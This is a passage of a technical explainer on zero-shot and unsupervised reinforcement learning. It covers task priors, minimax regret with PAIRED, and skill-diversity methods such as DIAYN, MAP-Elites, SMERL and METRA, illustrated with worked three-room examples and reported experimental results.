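Here $z$ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance $C^{-1}$, and $d_{\pi_z}(s)$ is the share of time the agent spends in state $s$ under $\pi_z$, with later visits weighted less. The matrix $C$ measures how large the features are and how they vary together. Rescaling the features can't lower the loss, because the codes have covariance $C^{-1}$, so multiplying all the features by ten makes the codes ten times smaller.

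In each training iteration, the system can then draw some codes, improve each policy $\pi_z$ for the reward $\varphi(s)^\top z$, estimate which states the policies visit, and adjust the features to raise $\varphi(s)^\top z$ in those states. Sparse priors need a different formula, but Ollivier also gives an algorithm for them. A developer can mix priors by alternating between the two types of training step.

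### One feature and three rooms

In the three-room example, suppose the rewards $r_A$, $r_B$ and $r_C$ are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1. An agent that knows all three rewards goes to the best room and earns 0.846 on average. (Some AI safety researchers use averages of this kind, over the best attainable values, to define an agent's power.) An agent that knows none of them earns 0 on average, whichever room it picks.

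Now suppose the code is a single number, $z = \varphi_A r_A + \varphi_B r_B + \varphi_C r_C$, with the feature scaled so that the squares of its three values add up to 1. The mean rewards given $z$ are $z\varphi_A$, $z\varphi_B$ and $z\varphi_C$. The best policy goes to the room with the highest feature value when $z$ is positive and the room with the lowest when $z$ is negative. The average score is 0.399 times the gap between the highest and lowest feature values.

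| What the code measures | Feature values for A, B, C | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| The reward in A | 1, 0, 0 | 0.399 |
| A minus the average of B and C | 0.816, −0.408, −0.408 | 0.489 |
| A minus B | 0.707, −0.707, 0 | 0.564 |

A single linear feature does best by comparing two rooms, such as A and B, and any pair works equally well. Including C in the comparison of A with B makes the score worse, because a high average for B and C doesn't show which of them is better. The optimal agent therefore never enters C. If the rewards are $(0, 0, 5)$, the code is 0, and the agent goes to A or B and gets no reward.

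Ollivier describes the training dynamics as "rich-get-richer". If the feature starts at $(0.8, -0.5, -0.3)$, the policies visit only A and B. Training therefore raises the feature in A and lowers it in B, and C's share of the feature shrinks towards zero. The same happens in larger environments where the agent can reach any state and stay there, provided $\gamma$ is close to 1. With one feature and any Gaussian prior, the best strategy is to check the reward in two states and go to the better one. A Dirichlet prior only changes which two states it checks, favouring states that are far apart because nearby states have similar rewards.

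Adding features helps, and two are enough for three rooms: the differences A − B and B − C determine which room is best, so the agent earns the full 0.846. But a realistic environment has vastly more states than the code has numbers, so the problem remains.

A sparse prior leads to very different features. If every task is "reach A", "reach B" or "reach C", a single feature with the values 1, 2 and 3 gives each task its own code, so the agent can do all three perfectly. On the random normal rewards, the same feature would earn at most 0.213. Because the features that are optimal for one of these priors do badly under the other, Ollivier recommends mixing priors, though he says it is unclear how much this helps. He argues that the features are optimal for the assumed prior, so if they seem undesirably narrow, that prior doesn't match the tasks people care about.

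By the same reasoning, there is no reason to expect the forward-backward method to be optimal when the prior is known. It is designed to represent the long-term behaviour of many policies, which makes it more like a world model than a method optimised for particular tasks. Ollivier also notes that a linear code limits what the agent can distinguish. One remedy is to compute a rough code first and use it to choose the features for a more precise one. In principle, two such levels are enough to represent any mapping from rewards to codes. None of this helps if the reward function is uncertain at test time, in which case he suggests meta-reinforcement learning.

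### A diversity method with a hidden prior

Ollivier's loss is almost the same as that of VISR, an older method introduced by Hansen, Dabney and colleagues in *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (2019). VISR was designed to make an agent learn many distinguishable behaviours before seeing any reward, not to maximise average performance on later tasks. It draws a random code $z$, trains a policy to reach states where $\varphi(s)^\top z$ is high, and adjusts the features $\varphi$ to increase this product in the states that the policy visits. This makes the code easier to guess from the states, which increases the mutual information between them, a common measure of diversity.

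These are the steps of Ollivier's loop, except that VISR forces the codes and each state's features to have length 1 instead of drawing the codes with covariance $C^{-1}$. Apart from this difference, VISR maximises the average score under a white-noise prior. A developer who uses it therefore still assumes something about the future tasks, roughly that the rewards in different states are unrelated.

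Hansen and colleagues tested VISR on 57 Atari games. The agent played for 250 million steps without seeing the score and then for 100,000 steps with it, and reached human-level performance on 12 games. The agent needed the scored steps to estimate its code, so this was not strictly zero-shot. But the result does show that behaviours learned under such an unrealistic prior can be useful in games designed for people.

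### Random networks and random labels

Frans, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*, take the more direct approach of inventing reward functions and training on them. A third of these functions reward reaching a randomly chosen state, a third are random linear functions of the state, and the rest are small neural networks with random weights. An encoder compresses a sample of states and their rewards into a code, from which a decoder must predict the rewards in other states. The researchers then train one policy to act well on all the invented rewards, given their codes. Because the encoder is a neural network, the code needn't be a linear function of the reward.

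In simulated maze, kitchen and walking tasks, the method matched or beat earlier methods, which had done well either at reaching goals or on rewards with more structure, but not both. Frans and colleagues call the prior a design choice. They avoided completely random functions because no code can compress them, and suggest that developers who know something about the later tasks adjust the mixture to suit. Ollivier objects that nobody knows how sensitive the results are to this choice.

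An assumed prior can also serve to evaluate a model that someone has already trained. Patel and Balestriero (2025), in *taskpriors*, do this for image models, where a task is a way of sorting pictures into classes. They assume that similar pictures usually belong together. If $K_{ij}$ measures the similarity of pictures $i$ and $j$, the probability that a task puts them in the same class is

$$P(\text{same class}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-K_{ij}/T}}$$

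The probability is 0.88 when $K_{ij}/T$ is 2 and 0.12 when it is −2. The researcher sets $T$, the *temperature*. At a very high temperature, every pair has a probability of about one half, which restores the equal weights that make all learners tie. At lower temperatures, the researcher can use a simple sum over pairs of pictures to estimate how well a model's own similarities fit the average task, and another to calculate the variance between tasks, without needing a new benchmark.

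Patel and Balestriero compared these estimates with the accuracy of simple classifiers built on 33 vision models. The correlation was 0.78 for the mean and 0.42 for the variance. They drew the classification tasks from the prior itself, so the result shows that the formula is a reasonable shortcut but doesn't show that the prior resembles what users will ask for. In the main comparison, the similarities that defined the prior came from EfficientNet-B5, and EfficientNet ranked first. A model generally got a higher mean when its own similarities defined the prior.

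### How well behavioural foundation models work

*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) compares five ways of learning features on nine tasks from OGBench, a set of simulated navigation and manipulation problems, and also tests a new way of choosing the code. The table gives average success rates when the agent receives measurements of its body and surroundings instead of camera images.

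| Method for learning features | Code from least squares | Code from the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 13.0% | 18.0% |
| ICVF | 25.8% | 28.3% |
| HILP | 31.1% | 39.1% |
| Forward-backward | 40.8% | 44.8% |
| TD-JEPA | 32.6% | 45.3% |

The averages hide large differences between tasks. With least squares, the forward-backward agent succeeded 77.5% of the time in one medium-sized maze, but only 1.9% of the time on a task with two cubes. The agent was told each task and had already practised in the environment, so unforeseen demands don't explain most of the failures.

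Some of them come from the last step, which converts the reward into a code. Suppose that one state in a thousand has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0. Predicting 0 everywhere gives an average squared error of only 0.001, but gives no information about where to go. Least squares can therefore fit the many worthless states well and still rank the valuable one below them. Tu and colleagues start with the least-squares code and adjust it to widen the gap between the predicted rewards of good and bad states, without moving too far from the original predictions. The adjustment takes about a second and changes neither the features nor the policies.

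Longer codes don't necessarily solve the problem. In one maze, HILP with least squares succeeded 74.3% of the time with 50 features but 9.2% with 500. The new method succeeded 79.6% of the time with 500, so the model already contained useful policies that least squares had failed to select.

Two existing methods that adjust the code over 20 episodes with rewards did worse than least squares without practice. They averaged 20.8% and 27.7% across the five kinds of features, compared with 28.7% for least squares and 35.1% for the new method. With HILP features, the new method scored 39.1%, about the same as the 37.7% of an agent trained specifically to reach goals. Its gains were smaller but more consistent on tasks with more frequent rewards, and it improved performance on 42 of 45 tasks for a simulated humanoid.

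All these averages depend on which tasks the benchmark's designers included and how much weight each task gets. A developer with no basis for choosing the weights may prefer an objective that doesn't need them.

### Minimising the largest regret

*Minimax regret* chooses the policy whose largest regret, the gap in brackets below, is as small as possible:

$$\min_\pi \; \max_T \; \left[\max_{\pi'} V_T(\pi') - V_T(\pi)\right]$$

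In the three-room example, suppose that rewards can be anywhere between 0 and 1 and the agent doesn't know the task. If it always goes to A, its regret on "reach B" is 1, the largest possible. If it chooses each room with probability 1/3, its regret is highest on "reach A", "reach B" and "reach C", where it scores 1/3 and has a regret of 2/3. No other policy has a lower maximum regret, because the worst case is always a task that rewards only the room the agent is least likely to enter, and the probability of entering that room is at most 1/3.

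Unlike minimax regret, averaging gives no reason to prefer the even mix when the three goals are equally likely. If A is the right room half the time, always going to A averages 0.5, while the even mix still averages 1/3. Minimax regret protects against a wrong guess about the probabilities, but it gives a lower score when the guess would have been right.

Maximising the lowest score instead would not help to choose a policy in the three rooms, because every policy scores 0 on the task $(0, 0, 0)$ and so has the same lowest score. Every policy also has a regret of 0 on that task, since no better score is possible, so the task does not affect a choice based on regret.

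Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trace these rules to mid-century decision theory. Abraham Wald proposed maximising the worst outcome and Leonard Savage proposed minimising the worst regret, while treating all possibilities as equally likely goes back to Laplace. They also prove that minimax regret will choose a policy that succeeds on every solvable task, if one exists, provided that the gap between success and failure scores exceeds the range of scores within each. For example, suppose every success scores between 0.8 and 1 and every failure between 0 and 0.1. A policy that succeeds on every solvable task has a regret of at most 0.2, whereas a policy that fails on even one has a regret of at least 0.7 on that task.

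### Estimating regret with a second agent

Nobody knows the best possible score in a complicated environment. Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a method called PAIRED, which trains three networks together. One network, the generator, creates environments, for example by placing the walls, the goal and the starting position in a maze. The *protagonist*, the agent the developer wants to train, then tries the environment several times, and so does a second agent, the *antagonist*. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average. Training rewards the protagonist for lowering this number and the antagonist and generator for raising it.

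The generator gets no reward for a maze that neither agent can solve, or for one that both solve equally well. Since faster solutions score higher, it does best with the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. As the protagonist improves, the generator has to make harder mazes, which produces a curriculum without anyone designing it. The protagonist's policy minimises the largest regret if the three networks reach an equilibrium in which none can gain by changing, and the generator and antagonist are jointly doing as well as they can. Training doesn't always reach such an equilibrium.

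Dennis and colleagues tested the agents on hand-drawn mazes. In the Labyrinth maze, the PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against a generator that simply lowered their score and 0% for agents trained on random layouts. In a harder maze, the success rates were 18%, 0% and 0%. They also compared the methods on a simulated hopping robot, with the adversary pushing on the robot's joints. Once the score-lowering adversary could use its full strength, it made the task impossible and drove the robot's reward to zero, while the PAIRED adversary kept the task feasible.

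Training on high-regret cases can also bring rare cases into training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the top-left corner of a maze. If the cheese is elsewhere in only 0.5% of the mazes and each maze is worth at most 1, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.005 on average, which imperfect training may never correct. But its regret in one of the unusual mazes can be close to 1, so a generator that selects mazes for high regret would tend to choose them.

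In their experiments, training on a fixed random mixture produced mice that went to the corner unless at least about 10% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. The regret-based methods worked at 1%, and some at lower rates. They did less well when the estimates of regret were poor. In a game with keys and chests, one of them did worse than random mixtures because the agent rarely achieved a high score in the unusual levels by luck, so the method underestimated the score possible there. With exact regret, which the researchers could compute only because the games were simple, the same method succeeded at every non-zero rate they tried, down to one level in 100,000.

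Estimating regret remains an open problem. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, report that existing approximations fail to identify challenging levels, and that this problem worsens in larger environments. They propose a better approximation and a generator that gets more frequent feedback. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) instead favours levels that the agent solves on some attempts but not others. This is easier to measure than regret but loses the worst-case guarantee.

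Even when regret is computed exactly, minimising the largest regret can leave an agent performing poorly on some tasks if regret is unavoidable on others. Suppose that half the hubs have windows in their doors, so the agent can see which room has the reward, and half don't. Without windows, the largest regret can't fall below 2/3. An agent that succeeds only 40% of the time with windows has a regret of 0.6 there, which is lower than 2/3 and so doesn't affect the maximum. Improving in those hubs therefore doesn't improve the objective, although the agent could succeed in them every time.

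### Who supplies the tasks

This line of work is called *unsupervised environment design*. The developer supplies an environment with some settings left open, such as the positions of the walls, and an algorithm chooses the settings during training. (POET, an earlier system, evolved a population of environments and agents.) Dennis and colleagues present this division of labour as an advantage, because describing what can vary is much easier than estimating how often each variation will occur. Their agents learned to handle mazes although the generator had been given no description of a maze.

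The guarantee covers only what the settings can express. A generator that can only place walls, for example, will never produce a locked door. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that when all the original mazes had the cheese in the corner, a generator could still correct the mouse if its edits could move the cheese. If they couldn't, the generator had no way to create the mazes that would have exposed the mistake. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) widens the choice by generating the task together with the level, but the developer still has to define the space from which both come.

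## Diversity as a substitute objective

An assumed prior and a regret objective both need a description of the possible tasks. Diversity measures start from the agent's behaviour instead. If nobody knows which behaviour a future task will require, the agent can learn many and choose among them when the task arrives. In *One Solution is Not All You Need*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020) give the example of a person who remembers several paths through a forest and can still get through when the shortest is blocked, unlike an agent that has learned only that one.

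Training for diversity requires a numerical measure of how different behaviours are from one another, and the choice of measure largely determines what the agent learns.

### Skills that an observer can tell apart

A *skill* is one of several policies that an agent learns without a reward and selects by a code $z$. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, train skills so that an observer can tell from the agent's state which one it is using. Their method, DIAYN, is built around the mutual information between the skill $Z$ and the state $S$:

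$$I(S;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S)$$

$H(Z)$ is the observer's uncertainty about the skill before seeing a state, and $H(Z \mid S)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterward. With three equally likely skills, $H(Z)$ is $\log_2 3$, or 1.585 bits. In the three-room example, suppose each skill goes to its own room. If we ignore the hub, which all the skills share, the observer can identify the skill from the room, so no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 1.585 bits, the maximum for three skills. If every skill picks doors at random, the mutual information is 0.

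DIAYN adds a term, $H(A \mid S, Z)$, that rewards each skill for acting as randomly as possible. To act randomly and still be recognisable, a skill has to stay far from the states that other skills visit, because otherwise a random step could take it into one of them. The observer identifies skills from states rather than actions, since an action may have no visible effect. For example, an observer can't tell how hard a robot arm is gripping a cup if the cup doesn't move.

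Calculating the observer's uncertainty exactly is impractical in a large environment, so DIAYN trains a second network, the *discriminator*, to guess the skill. Its guess $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability it gives to code $z$ after seeing state $s$. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a code $z$ at random, with equal probabilities, and keep it for the whole episode.
2. Let the policy $\pi_z$ act, and ask the discriminator to guess the code at every state.
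3. Give the policy the reward $\log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$, where $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing that code.
4. Adjust the policy to earn more reward and the discriminator to guess better.

Small accidental differences between skills grow during this process. Suppose skill 1 chooses room A half the time and rooms B and C a quarter of the time each, while skills 2 and 3 favor B and C in the same way. When the agent is in A, a well-trained discriminator gives skill 1 a probability of 1/2. The reward for skill 1 is $\log_2(0.5 \times 3) = 0.585$ in A and $\log_2(0.25 \times 3) = -0.415$ in B or C, so training makes skill 1 choose A more often. The discriminator then gives skill 1 a higher probability in A, which raises the reward there further.

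The average reward at the start of this example is 0.085 bits. *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (2021) explains that the average reward estimates the logarithm of the effective number of distinct skills, so 0.085 bits corresponds to about 1.06 skills and 1.585 bits to 3.

Keeping the codes equally likely was important. An earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control, also learned how often to use each skill. It sampled the most distinctive skills more and more often, so the others got little training and it ended up with only a handful in use.

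Eysenbach and colleagues tested DIAYN on simulated robots. A two-legged "cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, though never in a straight line. In several standard benchmarks, one of the skills solved the task although the agent had never received the task's reward. A network that started from the best skill for a task also learned the task faster than one that started from random weights, not counting the time spent learning the skills. The researchers also trained a controller to choose a new skill every few steps, which let the cheetah jump hurdles and the ant visit five points in order. The controller needed training on each task, so these last results concern faster learning rather than zero-shot adaptation.

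### Three rooms or one lamp

Suppose room A contains a lamp that can be off, dim or bright. The agent could learn three skills that all take it to A but set the lamp differently. The lamp setting identifies the skill as well as the room did, so the mutual information is again 1.585 bits. But no skill takes the agent into B or C, so it scores 0 on "reach B" and "reach C".

Eysenbach and colleagues recognise this problem, noting that skills can be distinguishable by slight differences in states without being meaningfully diverse. The term that rewards random actions is meant to help. If a random action could change the lamp's setting, the term favours separate rooms, where the agent can move at random without leaving. The term makes much less difference if the lamp locks once the agent has set it.

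Adding skills also helps, up to a point. With five skills, the highest possible score is $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits, and the agent can reach it only by using all three lamp settings and both of the other rooms. But if the lamp has 1,000 settings, the agent needs 1,002 skills before the objective forces it to visit both B and C. A real robot's joints are like such a lamp, because they can be held at an enormous number of angles. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) reports that methods of this kind often learn simple, static behaviours that cover little of the environment.

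The measure also discourages skills that overlap. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that DIAYN by default discourages two skills from visiting the same state, and suggests countering this with an external reward, curiosity or a more structured code. Skills still overlapped in one DIAYN experiment, where they shared a hallway because it led to a large room where they could separate.

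### What mutual information guarantees

In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) ask how well such skills prepare an agent for an unknown reward function. They describe a policy by the share of time it spends in each state, counting later visits less. In the three rooms, ignoring the hub, these shares are $(p_A, p_B, p_C)$, so the possible policies form a triangle whose corners are "always A", "always B" and "always C".

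For any reward function that depends only on the state, a policy's score is a weighted sum of these shares, so at least one corner is optimal. Each corner is also optimal for some such reward function. An agent with a skill for every corner could therefore do any of these tasks optimally by choosing the right skill.

Maximising mutual information places every skill at a corner, so each skill is optimal for some task. However, it can leave corners out. Suppose the doors in the hub are unreliable and lead to the rooms with these probabilities:

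| Door | Room A | Room B | Room C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| 2 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | 35% | 35% | 30% |

Two skills, one using door 1 and the other door 2, have a mutual information of 0.90 bits, because an observer can tell them apart unless the agent lands in C. Adding an equally likely third skill that uses door 3 lowers this to 0.64 bits, because its results look like a mixture of the others. Maximizing mutual information therefore excludes door 3. If the task is "reach C", the agent's best skill succeeds 10% of the time, while a skill using door 3 would succeed 30% of the time.

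More codes would not solve this. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine prove that, under a mild technical condition, the number of distinct skills is at most the number of states, and the remaining codes duplicate those skills. The number of corners can be as high as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With 4 actions and 10 states, there can be as many as 1,048,576 corners but at most 10 distinct skills. Eysenbach and his colleagues knew of no practical algorithm that finds every corner.

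Their other main result is more encouraging. The skills' average distribution over states, which the agent gets by choosing a skill at random, is the best starting point for adapting to the worst-case reward function. The proof assumes that the agent adapts by minimising the following cost once it learns the reward function $r$:

$$\min_{\rho^*}\left[\max_{\rho^+} \mathbb{E}_{\rho^+}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho^*}[r] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^* \,\|\, \rho)\right]$$

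Here $\rho$ gives the shares of time before adaptation, $\rho^*$ the shares after adaptation, and $\rho^+$ the best possible shares for this reward. The difference between the expected rewards is the agent's regret. The last term is the *KL divergence*, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and it penalises the agent for moving far from $\rho$.

With reliable doors, the solution multiplies each room's starting share by $e^{r}$ and rescales the shares to add up to 1. Suppose C has a reward of 5 and the other rooms have 0. An agent that starts with a share of 1/3 in each room moves to 98.7% in C, while one that starts with 1% in C reaches 60%. Since the rewarding room could be any of the three, the even start is the safest.

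Pushing skills apart produces a good starting point because it also moves their average towards whichever policy is furthest from it. A town might similarly place a fire station to minimise the distance to the furthest house.

The assumption about adaptation is strong because it lets the agent directly change the share of time it spends in each state, in a single exact step. A real agent can change only the weights of its network, and it has to explore to find out how those changes affect the states it visits. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine themselves call the procedure "somewhat unrealistic and idealized". Adaptation also takes place after the reward arrives, so the guarantee doesn't cover an agent that simply chooses one of its skills and runs it, and the missing corners matter most for that agent.

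### An archive of ways to walk

*Quality-diversity* methods, which come from research on evolutionary algorithms, look for solutions that are both different from one another and effective, because diversity alone does not make a skill useful. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues used MAP-Elites, one of these methods, to help a six-legged robot keep walking after damage. Engineers usually prepare robots for damage by listing possible faults and writing a plan for each, but this fails when a fault isn't on the list.

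The *behaviour descriptor*, which describes a gait, was the proportion of time that each of the robot's six legs touched the ground. Rounding each proportion to one of five values gave $5^6 = 15{,}625$ types of gait, and each type had one cell in an archive. A set of 36 numbers controlled how the robot moved its legs.

MAP-Elites fills the archive in a simulation of the undamaged robot. It starts with 400 random controllers, measures how far the robot walks in five seconds with each one, and places each controller in the cell for its type of gait. It then repeatedly picks a controller from the archive, copies it with a few random changes and tests the copy. The copy goes into the cell for its type of gait if that cell is empty or holds a slower controller. A limping gait therefore stays in the archive unless a faster gait with the same limp replaces it. After 40 million tests, which took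 about two weeks on one computer, the archive held roughly 13,000 gaits.

When the robot's performance drops, it tries the most promising gait from the archive without first diagnosing the damage. If the gait is slower than the simulation predicted, the robot lowers its predictions for that gait and similar ones, then tries another. It stops when it finds a gait at least 90% as fast as the best remaining prediction.

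Cully and colleagues tested this on a physical robot, with 40 runs per condition. They compared it with a standard hand-designed gait that keeps at least three legs on the ground. The table gives the archive method's median speeds.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | Gait found with the archive (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
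| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift leg repair | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four conditions with an unrepaired fault, the robot typically needed eight trials and just over a minute. This is few-shot adaptation, since the robot practises before settling on a gait, but nobody had trained it on any of the faults.

After 17 simulated trials with one leg missing, the robot walked at 0.26 m/s with the full method, 0.21 m/s with gaits picked at random from the archive, and 0.04 m/s with a standard search over the 36 control parameters that did not use the archive. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a varied archive of good gaits, and less came from the method of searching it.

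The archive also helped on slopes, although the simulation had included only flat ground. On slopes from 20 degrees down to 20 degrees up, the method found faster gaits than the hand-designed one. But the goal was still to walk forwards quickly. An archive that keeps only the fastest gait of each type may contain nothing useful for a robot that has to carry a full glass of water.

### Several policies for one task

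Kumar and colleagues apply a similar idea to reinforcement learning. Their method, SMERL, learns several policies for one task and makes them as distinguishable as possible, provided that each still does the task well:

$$\max_\theta \; I(\tau; z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(\pi_z) \ge R(\pi^*) - \varepsilon \;\text{ for every } z$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of the policy network, $\tau$ is the agent's path through the states, $R$ is the expected total reward in the training environment, and $\pi^*$ is the best policy there. In practice, SMERL adds DIAYN's reward to the task reward only when the policy's score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy's.

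In the three-room example, suppose the rewards are 1 for A, 0.95 for B and 0.1 for C, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. SMERL can keep one policy that goes to A and another that goes to B. If someone later locks A, the agent still has a good policy. But it has not learned to go to C, so it has no good policy if both A and B are locked or the reward moves to C.

The theory matches this example. With enough codes, SMERL covers every altered environment whose best policy would score within $\varepsilon$ of the best score in the original environment and follow the same path in both environments. Raising $\varepsilon$ covers more changes but also allows worse policies.

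The researchers tested five policies at a time on simulated running, walking and hopping robots. They added obstacles, pushed on a joint or switched off some motors. In each altered environment, the agent tried every policy once and kept the best. SMERL did at least as well as ordinary training in all nine combinations of robot and change, whether ordinary training produced one policy or five. DIAYN trained without the task's reward solved the task only occasionally.

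The next table shows how five SMERL policies performed when the researchers pushed on one of the running robot's joints. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Force | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −86 | −87 | −133 | −77 | −72 |
| 300 | −223 | −357 | −398 | −1,239 | −424 |
| 500 | −869 | −528 | −284 | −1,196 | −670 |
| 900 | −1,249 | −1,238 | −1,425 | −1,264 | −1,283 |

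Policy 5 was the best in training but second worst at a force of 300. Policy 3 was the worst in training but the best at 500. A developer who kept only policy 5 would have thrown away the policies that later did well. At 900, all five did badly. Every method compared failed most of the tests when the change was large.

Derek and Isola (2021), in *Adaptable Agent Populations via a Generative Model of Policies*, replace the fixed set of policies with a continuous range. Their method, ADAP, trains one network that turns a code of three numbers into a policy. During training, it maximises the task's reward minus a penalty for policies that act alike:

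$$L_{\text{div}} = \mathbb{E}_{s,\, z_i,\, z_j}\left[\exp\left(-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{z_i}(s) \,\|\, \pi_{z_j}(s)\big)\right)\right]$$

The penalty compares the action probabilities of two randomly chosen policies in the same state. It is 1 if they are identical and approaches 0 as they diverge. For example, if one policy turns left 90% of the time and the other turns right 90% of the time, the penalty is about 0.17. (The published version also smooths the probabilities slightly.)

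The researchers trained agents in Farmworld, a grid where agents survive by getting food from chickens and towers. They then changed the world and searched for a code that suited the new conditions, without changing the network. For comparison, they took a network trained without the diversity penalty and trained it further in the changed world. The table gives the agents' average lifetimes.

| Change to Farmworld | Ordinary network after 2,000 more episodes | ADAP after a 200-episode search |
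|---|---|---|
| A wall stands between agents and food | 40 | 47.5 |
| All food is in a far corner | 60 | 74 |
| Food is rich but slow to return | 55.2 | 158 |

Some of the successful behaviours began as arbitrary differences. One kind of agent preferred to go up when its health was high and down when it was low. This habit had no obvious purpose in training, but it took the agent around the wall.

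ADAP did worse than ordinary training in a tiny world where agents had to gather food very quickly. Derek and Isola suggest that this world was the most similar to training, so giving up some reward for variety didn't help. ADAP also failed to find a very successful policy when chickens became poisonous. An agent that avoided chickens during training would have lost half its food, so the reward probably discouraged that behaviour. When the researchers changed the training rules so that each agent could eat only one kind of food, some policies specialised in towers, and the search then found agents that survived among poisonous chickens. The range of behaviours in the population therefore depended on which ones agents could adopt during training without losing too much reward.

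### Who decides what counts as different

All these methods require someone to choose the space in which to measure difference. DIAYN uses states, MAP-Elites uses the designer's descriptor, and ADAP uses action probabilities. ADAP therefore needs no description of behaviour, but it also counts differences that have no effect, such as which of two buttons an agent presses when neither does anything. Lintunen (2025), in *VendiRL*, objects that each method uses a single definition of diversity, which makes results hard to compare and leaves other kinds of diversity unexplored.

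Lintunen's alternative lets the user supply any function $k$ that gives two skills a similarity, usually between 0 and 1. The *Vendi Score* then turns the similarities of $n$ skills into an effective number of different skills:

$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix divided by $n$. The score ranges from 1, when the skills are identical, to $n$, when they have nothing in common. In one example, eight untrained skills scored 2.6, while eight skills trained with mutual information scored 7.6.

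The score depends heavily on $k$. If $k$ treats different lamp settings as completely dissimilar, the three lamp skills score 3. If it compares mainly the agent's location and gives each pair a similarity of 0.9, they score only 1.34. Both calculations are correct, but we can't tell from them which similarity function will suit later tasks. Lintunen trained agents directly on this score in a simple two-dimensional box, and different similarity functions produced visibly different sets of movements. This confirms that the user can control the kind of diversity, but the experiment didn't test whether the skills help with later tasks.

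The experiments with damaged robots suggest that the choice of descriptor sometimes matters little. Cully and colleagues repeated the walking experiment in simulation with 11 other descriptors, such as the energy each leg used or the body's tilt. After 17 trials, every median speed was within 17% of the original. Even descriptors made from six randomly selected measurements gave 0.232 m/s, compared with 0.241 m/s for the original. But the researchers had already chosen the pool of 63 measurements for their relevance to walking, so the result doesn't show that descriptors unrelated to walking would work as well.

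The choice of descriptor mattered more for a robot arm that had to drop a ball into a bin. The researchers described each arm position only by the gripper's location, and for each location the archive kept the arm position with the most even joint angles. The method succeeded in every run for 12 of 14 kinds of damage, but in only 60% and 80% of runs for the other two. For those two, the archive didn't contain the positions the damaged arm needed, which the researchers attributed mainly to their simple descriptor.

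Designers can also build in what they know about the later tasks when they choose what to measure diversity over. When Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues gave DIAYN's discriminator only the ant's centre of mass, the ant learned skills for moving around and did better at navigation. This helps if the later tasks involve going somewhere, but it misdirects learning if the ant will have to stand still and wave. Novelty search, an evolutionary method that rewards new behaviour, also depends on a measure that someone chooses.

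### Measuring difference by travel time

Park and colleagues propose a measure, *temporal distance*, that doesn't depend on how the designer describes states. It is the smallest number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to another. Mutual information ignores distance, so moving a finger slightly can count as much as crossing a field. Their method, METRA, looks for skills that take the agent to states far apart by this measure.

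METRA learns a function $\phi$ that places each state on a map with a few dimensions. Each code $z$ is a direction on the map, and the skill earns a reward for moving in that direction:

$$r = (\phi(s') - \phi(s))^\top z, \qquad \text{with } \|\phi(s') - \phi(s)\| \le 1$$

Here $s'$ is the state that follows $s$. The limit means that one step in the environment can cover at most one unit on the map. Over a whole episode, the rewards add up to the total distance travelled in the direction $z$. Training adjusts the map and the policy together, so the map's few dimensions go to the parts of the environment that take longest to cross. (VISR, whose hidden prior over tasks Ollivier identified, rewards the features of a state; METRA rewards the change in them.)

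Suppose the three rooms lie at the ends of corridors ten steps long, and changing the lamp to its next setting takes one step. Under METRA, switching the lamp from off to dim earns a reward of at most 1, but walking down a corridor can earn up to 10. METRA's reward therefore favors sending skills to different rooms, while DIAYN's does not.

METRA can also use the map to reach a goal state $g$ zero-shot. The agent computes the direction from $\phi(s)$ to $\phi(g)$ and uses the skill for that direction. Park and colleagues report that this gave the best results on all five of their goal-reaching tasks. They also compared METRA with 11 earlier methods, and only METRA learned varied ways of moving a simulated four-legged robot and humanoid using camera images alone. The researchers coloured the floor so that the agents could work out where they were.

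*Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026) reports a similar but less dramatic result, using DIAYN and METRA to provide a starting library of skills. A robot arm succeeded at closing a box 59% of the time with DIAYN and 81% with METRA, and at pushing a coffee cup 62% and 76% of the time. Adding the paper's own method for exploring and modelling the environment narrowed the gap to 79% against 94% for the box and 82% against 89% for the cup. Better use of the skills partly compensated for the weakness of the diversity measure.

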